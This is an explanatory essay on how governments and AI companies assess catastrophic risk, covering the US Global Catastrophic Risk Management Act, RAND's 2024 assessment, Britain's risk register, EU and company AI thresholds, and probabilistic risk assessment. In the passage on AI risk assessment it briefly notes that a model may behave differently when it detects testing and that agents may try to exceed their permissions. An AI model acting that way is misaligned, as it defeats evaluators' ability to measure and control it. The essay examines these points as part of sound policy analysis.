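Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. Under the text in the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must coordinate an assessment with officials from across the government, including the Departments of State, Energy and Defense and the space agency NASA. They had to report to Congress within a year, and must do so again every ten years. Each report must include:

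1. expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences
2. similar estimates for the most worrying threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible"
3. a full list of possible threats, even very unlikely ones
4. a forecast, in words and in numbers, of whether the risk will change significantly over the next ten years
5. an account of what limits the assessment and how research could improve it.

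Congress made an exception for individual threats where a credible estimate is impossible, but not for the total risk. Nobody can calculate the total when some of its parts are missing, but officials could ask experts to judge it directly, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did. If the risk is the same every year, the tournament's forecasts of a catastrophe by 2100 imply a risk over 30 years of about 8 per cent for the experts and 4 per cent for the superforecasters.

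The Act defines existential risk as only the potential for human extinction, so a permanent world dictatorship would count at most as a global catastrophic risk.

### RAND's assessment of 2024

FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security commissioned the first assessment from a research centre that RAND runs for the department. It appeared in autumn 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) examined six hazards in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. The table gives the main likelihoods from their summary and the direction in which they expect each risk to move.

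| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 300 m across: once in 100,000 years; 3 km across: once in 10 million years | Geological record, observations of space | Constant or falling |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, limited on global effects | Constant |
| Climate change | Below 1% for warming of over 4°C | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades | Rising |
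| Nuclear war | Published estimates from negligible to over 80% this century | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Rising |
| Pandemic | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and engineered diseases | Rising |
| AI | No figure | Very little | Rising |

These are likelihoods of events, most of which would leave survivors. If a supereruption happens once every 15,000 years, our species has probably lived through more than ten.

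Willis and colleagues give two reasons for not making probabilities their main result. The first is that the evidence is often too thin, because AI is new, supereruptions are rare and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. They think even structured elicitation of expert judgement would probably be inadequate for the newest risks. The second is that the six hazards arise in such different ways that ranking them by probability would obscure more than it clarified. They therefore asked the same questions about each hazard: how it could cause a catastrophe, what the consequences would be, what people could do and how good the evidence is.

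The first reason is stronger. If the yearly risk is constant, an 80 per cent chance of nuclear war in a century implies about a 38 per cent chance over 30 years. Over the same period, the chance of a supereruption is 0.2 per cent, and that of a three-kilometre asteroid is about three in a million. A total based on these figures would range from almost zero to 38 per cent, even without pandemics or AI. The summary gives no such total. The second reason does not justify leaving numbers out, since an assessor can print a probability beside a description, as this summary does for asteroids. The summary is also inconsistent, because it reports the range of published estimates for nuclear war but not for AI, although forecasters have published many AI estimates.

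The assessment covers four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. This lets an assessor recognise a catastrophe that kills few people but stops a society from functioning. Willis and colleagues also look for measures that people who care mainly about the present and people who care mainly about future generations could both support, rather than choosing between the two groups. One such measure is making communities better able to withstand disasters.

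Scientists usually call uncertainty "epistemic" when it comes from a lack of knowledge, which research could reduce, and "aleatory" when it comes from chance, which research cannot remove. Willis and colleagues instead use "aleatory" for things people could find out and "epistemic" for things people cannot know. An official who read their report with the usual definitions in mind could fund research on the wrong questions.

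The assessment's separate studies of the hazards concentrate on direct effects, and only a short passage in the last chapter describes how one hazard might affect another. A pandemic could raise the risk of war, a world that had just fought a nuclear war might be unable to organise a mission to deflect an asteroid, and a very large asteroid impact could set off a supervolcano. The passage doesn't estimate how strong these links are, but it lists interactions between hazards as one of four factors that drive the overall risk, along with technology, international governance and human development.

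Willis and colleagues then choose a kind of planning for each hazard by judging how far the harm would spread and how good the evidence is. Governments can deal with small asteroids and stronger hurricanes through their existing emergency plans. Natural pandemics and large asteroids need international plans. For AI, engineered pandemics and extreme climate change, where the evidence is poor, planners should test their strategies against many scenarios, as in robust decision-making. This is a practical use of a qualitative assessment, but it does not show how much money to spend on each hazard.

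The usefulness of the assessments also depends on the quality of the judgements. In the table of remedies, the entry for recovering from an AI catastrophe is "not applicable", because nobody knows what form the catastrophe would take. Yet the same chapter recommends general resilience because it might help against every hazard, including ones that nobody has foreseen. Spare communications equipment, for example, would be useful after many kinds of attack, including those planned with AI's help.

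Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, soon used the assessment in the argument over climate change, stressing that it does not identify climate change as an existential risk. He quotes a passage in which the threshold for a global health catastrophe is the death of a quarter of the population, about two billion people, and in which no published study is said to suggest that climate change could cause a single event of that size. But Pielke goes further than RAND's researchers when he calls the risks local and regional. They list runaway climate change among the events that could affect every country, and think warming of over 4°C could be catastrophic.

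### What followed

The assessment did not commit the government to anything. Its preface states that the results do not necessarily reflect the official views of the Department of Homeland Security. However, the Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, requires the department to add a strategy for catastrophes to each of the federal government's joint emergency plans. The strategy must cover people's basic needs and the possibility that several levels of critical infrastructure are out of action for a long time. According to the U.S. Code's notes on the Act, FEMA must then lead an exercise to test the strategy within a year.

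FEMA already holds a large national exercise every two years. The latest began in April 2026 and will continue into 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026) describes the subject of this exercise as managing the consequences of an emergency involving critical infrastructure. This is close to what Congress intended in the Act, but the series predates it. Legis1, a website that covers Congress, reports from the same research that the government has no formal system for tracking the lessons of these exercises, and that several agencies run their own without coordinating them. So one agency could find a weakness that the others never hear about.

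The agency in charge may also change. In May 2026 a council appointed by President Trump proposed replacing FEMA with a smaller body and giving states more responsibility for preparing for disasters. CBS News' *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role* (2026) reports that many of the changes would need Congress's approval, and that some disaster experts doubt whether every state could cope. Congress's audit office, GAO, put FEMA's disaster workforce on its list of high-risk problems in February 2025, and FEMA has since lost staff through voluntary redundancy programmes. No state can organise the country's response to a worldwide harvest failure, though states may be well placed to handle floods.

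### Britain's National Risk Register

The British government publishes a National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The 2025 edition covers almost 90 risks, from floods to attacks on infrastructure. For each, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a bad but plausible version of the event, and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The impact score combines several measures, including economic cost and disruption to services. The table shows the scale for deaths.

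| Score | Likelihood | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1 to 8 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1% | 9 to 40 |
| 3 | 1 to 5% | 41 to 200 |
| 4 | 5 to 25% | 201 to 1,000 |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 |

The likelihood covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, and the next two years for deliberate attacks. These short periods suit a local official deciding what to buy, but they make existential risks look small. Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe from all causes in a century is equivalent to about 0.9 per cent over five years, which would score 2. RAND's figure for a supereruption anywhere in the world is 0.03 per cent over five years, which would score 1, the same as a danger a thousand times less likely.

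The impact scale's top category has no upper limit, a common defect of risk matrices. The register's 2023 pandemic scenario involved about 840,000 deaths in Britain, but any event with more than 1,000 deaths gets the same score on this measure. A danger that grows over several decades may also never look urgent in a five-year assessment. In 2025 the government published a separate analysis of such "chronic" risks, including some from AI and climate change.

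Planning around one scenario for each risk has already caused problems. The 2017 register's scenario for an outbreak of a new infectious disease had up to 100 deaths, while a separate scenario for influenza was far worse. COVID-19, a new disease, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. The public inquiry into the pandemic concluded in its first report in 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong kind of pandemic, and recommended using a wider range of scenarios and considering how risks combine. A register that scores each event separately leaves out combinations such as a pandemic during a war, when hospitals are already full.

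### What the European code accepts

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) sets out how companies can meet their duties under the Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and names four risks that companies must always consider: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

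A company that signs this chapter must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but it need not use numbers. The code gives three examples of acceptable formats:

- a single verbal rating, such as "moderate" or "critical"
- a matrix with verbal ratings for probability and impact
- a matrix with numerical ranges for probability and for damage in euros.

The regulator can therefore receive "moderate" from one company and a range of percentages from another, and have no way to tell which risk is larger. Allowing both is understandable, since a company forced to give a percentage might invent one. But the regulator could ask for the reasoning behind "moderate" and the range of probabilities the company has in mind. The code also requires companies to define levels of risk at which they will take further precautions, and to base these levels on what their models can do.

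### Why companies use capability thresholds

A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do and the precautions the company will take if it can. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too.

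In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. The classification describes the model's abilities and does not include a probability that someone will use the model to cause a disaster. That probability would also depend on how many people want to cause one, whether they can get around the safeguards, and how quickly others fix the security flaws.

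Companies prefer capability thresholds largely because they can test them. An evaluator can give a model a protected computer system to attack and see whether it succeeds, but no test can measure the yearly probability of a catastrophe. A company can also announce in advance what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, but relying mainly on the thresholds for decisions until the estimates improve.

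An invented example shows how a company might combine calculation with judgement. Suppose society will accept one AI-assisted attack with mass casualties every 10,000 years. Each year, one in a million of a model's ten million users, or ten people, would attempt such an attack. If the model gave each attacker a 0.1 per cent chance of success, there would be one successful attack every 100 years, so the safeguards would have to stop 99 per cent of attackers to keep within the limit. The company can measure some of these quantities by testing the safeguards, but the number of attackers is close to a guess. If there were 100 attackers instead of ten, the safeguards would have to stop 99.9 per cent of them.

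Thresholds still depend on guesses like these, though less visibly, because deciding that a particular ability is dangerous enough to require a particular precaution means assuming something about attackers and damage. The gap between AI's scores on virology questions and its usefulness to novices in the laboratory showed that tests can also mislead.

Anthropic summarises some of its judgements in words. In 2026 it changed its risk label from "very low" to "low" between two system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The labels alone show that Anthropic's assessment of the risk rose, but not by how much. The change could mean a rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 or from one in 1,000 to one in 50, and these would call for very different responses. An AI company could avoid this ambiguity by publishing a fixed probability range for each phrase, as the climate panel does.

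### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for complex systems such as nuclear power stations and spacecraft. They list the events that could start an accident, use fault trees to estimate how often the safety systems would fail, and follow each possible sequence of events to its consequences. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a version for AI. Assessors would work through a system's capabilities, knowledge and opportunities to act, trace how each could lead to harm in society, and estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm. They would also record the reasons for every estimate.

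The main advantage of an explicit calculation is that a reader who disagrees with the total can find the step they disagree with, as Carlsmith claimed for his six premises. A company could also see which safeguard reduces the risk most, and regulators could compare the risk from AI with that from other industries, which already have limits on acceptable risk.

The history of nuclear power suggests that quantitative risk assessment is more useful for finding weaknesses than for estimating the overall probability of an accident. In 1975 the American Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted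 down after a small leak and several mistakes by its operators. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers when regulators were more concerned about breaks in large pipes.

By 2011 the world's power reactors had operated for roughly 15,000 years in total, and at least five had melted down, or about one for every 3,000 years of operation. The reactors varied too much in design for this rate to be strictly compared with the American estimate. Three of the five were at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled the backup power for several reactors at once. An analyst who treated those failures as independent would have thought such an accident almost impossible.

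AI is harder to assess than a reactor. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails from thousands of similar valves, but companies replace their AI models every few months. Attackers look for the weakest safeguard, so the chance that safeguard will fail depends on what they know about it. A model may also behave differently if it detects that someone is testing it. And as with every fault tree, the assessors may overlook the most important path to failure.

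These objections apply strongly to publishing and relying on a single probability of catastrophe for a model, but less to estimating quantities for which data exist, such as how often safeguards fail against skilled testers or how often an AI agent tries to exceed its permissions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the French organisation SaferAI, partly does this for cyberattacks. It divides them into steps and estimates how far AI would change the number of attackers, their chances of success and the damage. Insurers and security companies have records of real attacks, so other people can check at least some of the starting figures, but no comparable records exist for the loss of human control over AI.

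### Links that no agency owns

Governments usually divide responsibility for disasters among departments by hazard. Health officials plan for pandemics, defence officials for war and environment officials for climate change. Each department knows its own subject, but an official who studies how a war might spread disease may find that neither the health nor the defence department considers this part of its job.

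The bill in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-254* would have established an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk, which might have helped. The sections of the Act that require the assessment instead make the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA responsible for coordinating everyone else. This makes it clear who is responsible for the assessment, but neither official controls nuclear weapons policy or research on viruses.

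Britain has had a similar problem because it assigned each type of emergency to a lead department. The health department led on pandemics, although a pandemic also closes schools and interrupts trade. The COVID-19 inquiry recommended abolishing this system for emergencies that affect the whole country and having the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, lead instead.

International bodies also have separate mandates. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material, the World Health Organization responds to outbreaks and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews climate science. None of them is responsible for planning for the warming that would return if a pandemic interrupted solar geoengineering. This gap matters, since Stauffer and colleagues found that hazards that could escalate tend to be ones no government can manage alone. In the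 Pact for the Future (2024), United Nations members asked the Secretary-General to develop ways of responding to complex global shocks. That could help once a disaster has begun to spread, but someone must still study the connections between hazards beforehand.

The work need not be very large, because RAND's six hazards form only 15 pairs. A central office could assign one official to each pair, who would have to describe how either hazard might worsen the other, say how good the evidence is, and identify the department able to break the link. The office would need the power to obtain information from reluctant departments, especially about nuclear weapons and laboratories.

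Institutions may also choose a method because it gives the answer they want. A department can plan for the worst case to justify a bigger budget, or call the same danger speculative to avoid spending. A company can describe a risk as "low" without giving a figure that critics could use against it, or give a precise figure that outsiders can't check. Companies may also write exceptions into their own rules. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed and explain the decision publicly.

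An institution can make it harder to adjust an assessment to reach a preferred result by choosing the method in advance and letting outsiders see the evidence. When it changes a scale or threshold, it can publish the result under both the old and new versions so that readers can tell whether the risk has changed or only the way of describing it.

### Public deliberation and emergency powers

Cremer and Kemp want the public to have more influence over decisions about existential risk. They object to a small and fairly uniform group of experts advising powerful people on behalf of humanity. A more varied group is likely to notice different dangers and question assumptions that the experts share. Cremer and Kemp also expect citizens to be less willing to risk their own survival than the governments and companies that gain from dangerous technologies.

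Citizens' assemblies are one way to do this. In 2019 and 2020 France brought together 150 people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, to discuss climate policy. They heard from experts over about nine months and made 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass these on unchanged, but his government dropped or weakened many. The assembly shows that ordinary people can work through a technical subject. It is weaker evidence that they would choose safer policies, because the members had been asked to find ways to cut emissions.

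The same two critics worry that talk of existential threats could help governments justify extreme measures. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considered whether a civilisation in which anyone could build a devastating weapon might need constant surveillance of everyone. The case was hypothetical, and he discussed the dangers of such a system, but a government could still use the argument to demand powers before anyone had shown that the weapon existed. If it then used them to make its rule permanent, that would itself be an existential catastrophe.

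Governments sometimes misuse emergencies. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared countries' emergency laws with their deaths from natural disasters. Allowing for the severity of the disasters, they found that more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They had not expected this, and thought the most likely explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. A comparison between countries cannot prove that these laws caused the additional deaths, but it is a good reason to doubt that giving governments more power always improves their response.

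Delay can also kill people. The 2025 second report of Britain's COVID-19 inquiry cited modelling which suggested that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. There was no time to hold a nine-month assembly before that decision, and a president warned of incoming missiles may have ten minutes to respond. Expertise also matters because most citizens cannot judge whether a safety test for a virus laboratory is adequate, and their estimates of extinction risk change enormously with the wording of the question.

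These points justify letting experts and ministers act quickly during an emergency, but not letting them decide what their own powers should be. A legislature, advised by a citizens' assembly, can settle beforehand who may declare an emergency, what evidence they need and which rights they may not suspend. It can make the powers end after 30 days unless it votes to renew them. Decisions that develop over years, such as whether to begin solar geoengineering or permit a dangerous line of research, leave enough time for the public to deliberate on the decision itself.

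### A checklist for judging a published assessment

1. **Outcome.** Does the assessment concern extinction, a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, or a disaster with many deaths?
2. **Event or catastrophe.** Is the probability that of the event, such as a nuclear war, or that of the event ending in an existential catastrophe?
3. **Period.** How many years does the probability cover? A constant risk of 1 per cent in five years is about 18 per cent in a century.
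4. **Source of each number.** Did it come from a record of past events, a model or somebody's opinion? If it was opinion, who chose the experts, and how many dropped out?
5. **Meaning of the words.** If the assessor calls a risk "low", is there a range of probabilities for that word, and is the confidence in the evidence stated separately?
6. **Chance of error.** Has the assessor allowed for a mistake in the model, or only for uncertainty within it?
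7. **Values.** Whose lives count, how much do future people count, and what is the discount rate?
8. **Connections.** Which hazards could cause or worsen one another? Has the assessor looked for common causes and avoided counting the same danger twice?
9. **Sensitivity.** Would the recommendation survive if the probability were ten times higher or ten times lower?
10. **Side effects.** Could the proposed measure create a danger of its own, including a government or company with too much power?
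11. **Interests.** Who paid for the assessment, who chose the method, and did the method change after an unwelcome result?
12. **Responsibility.** Who has to act on the findings, by what date, and who will check?
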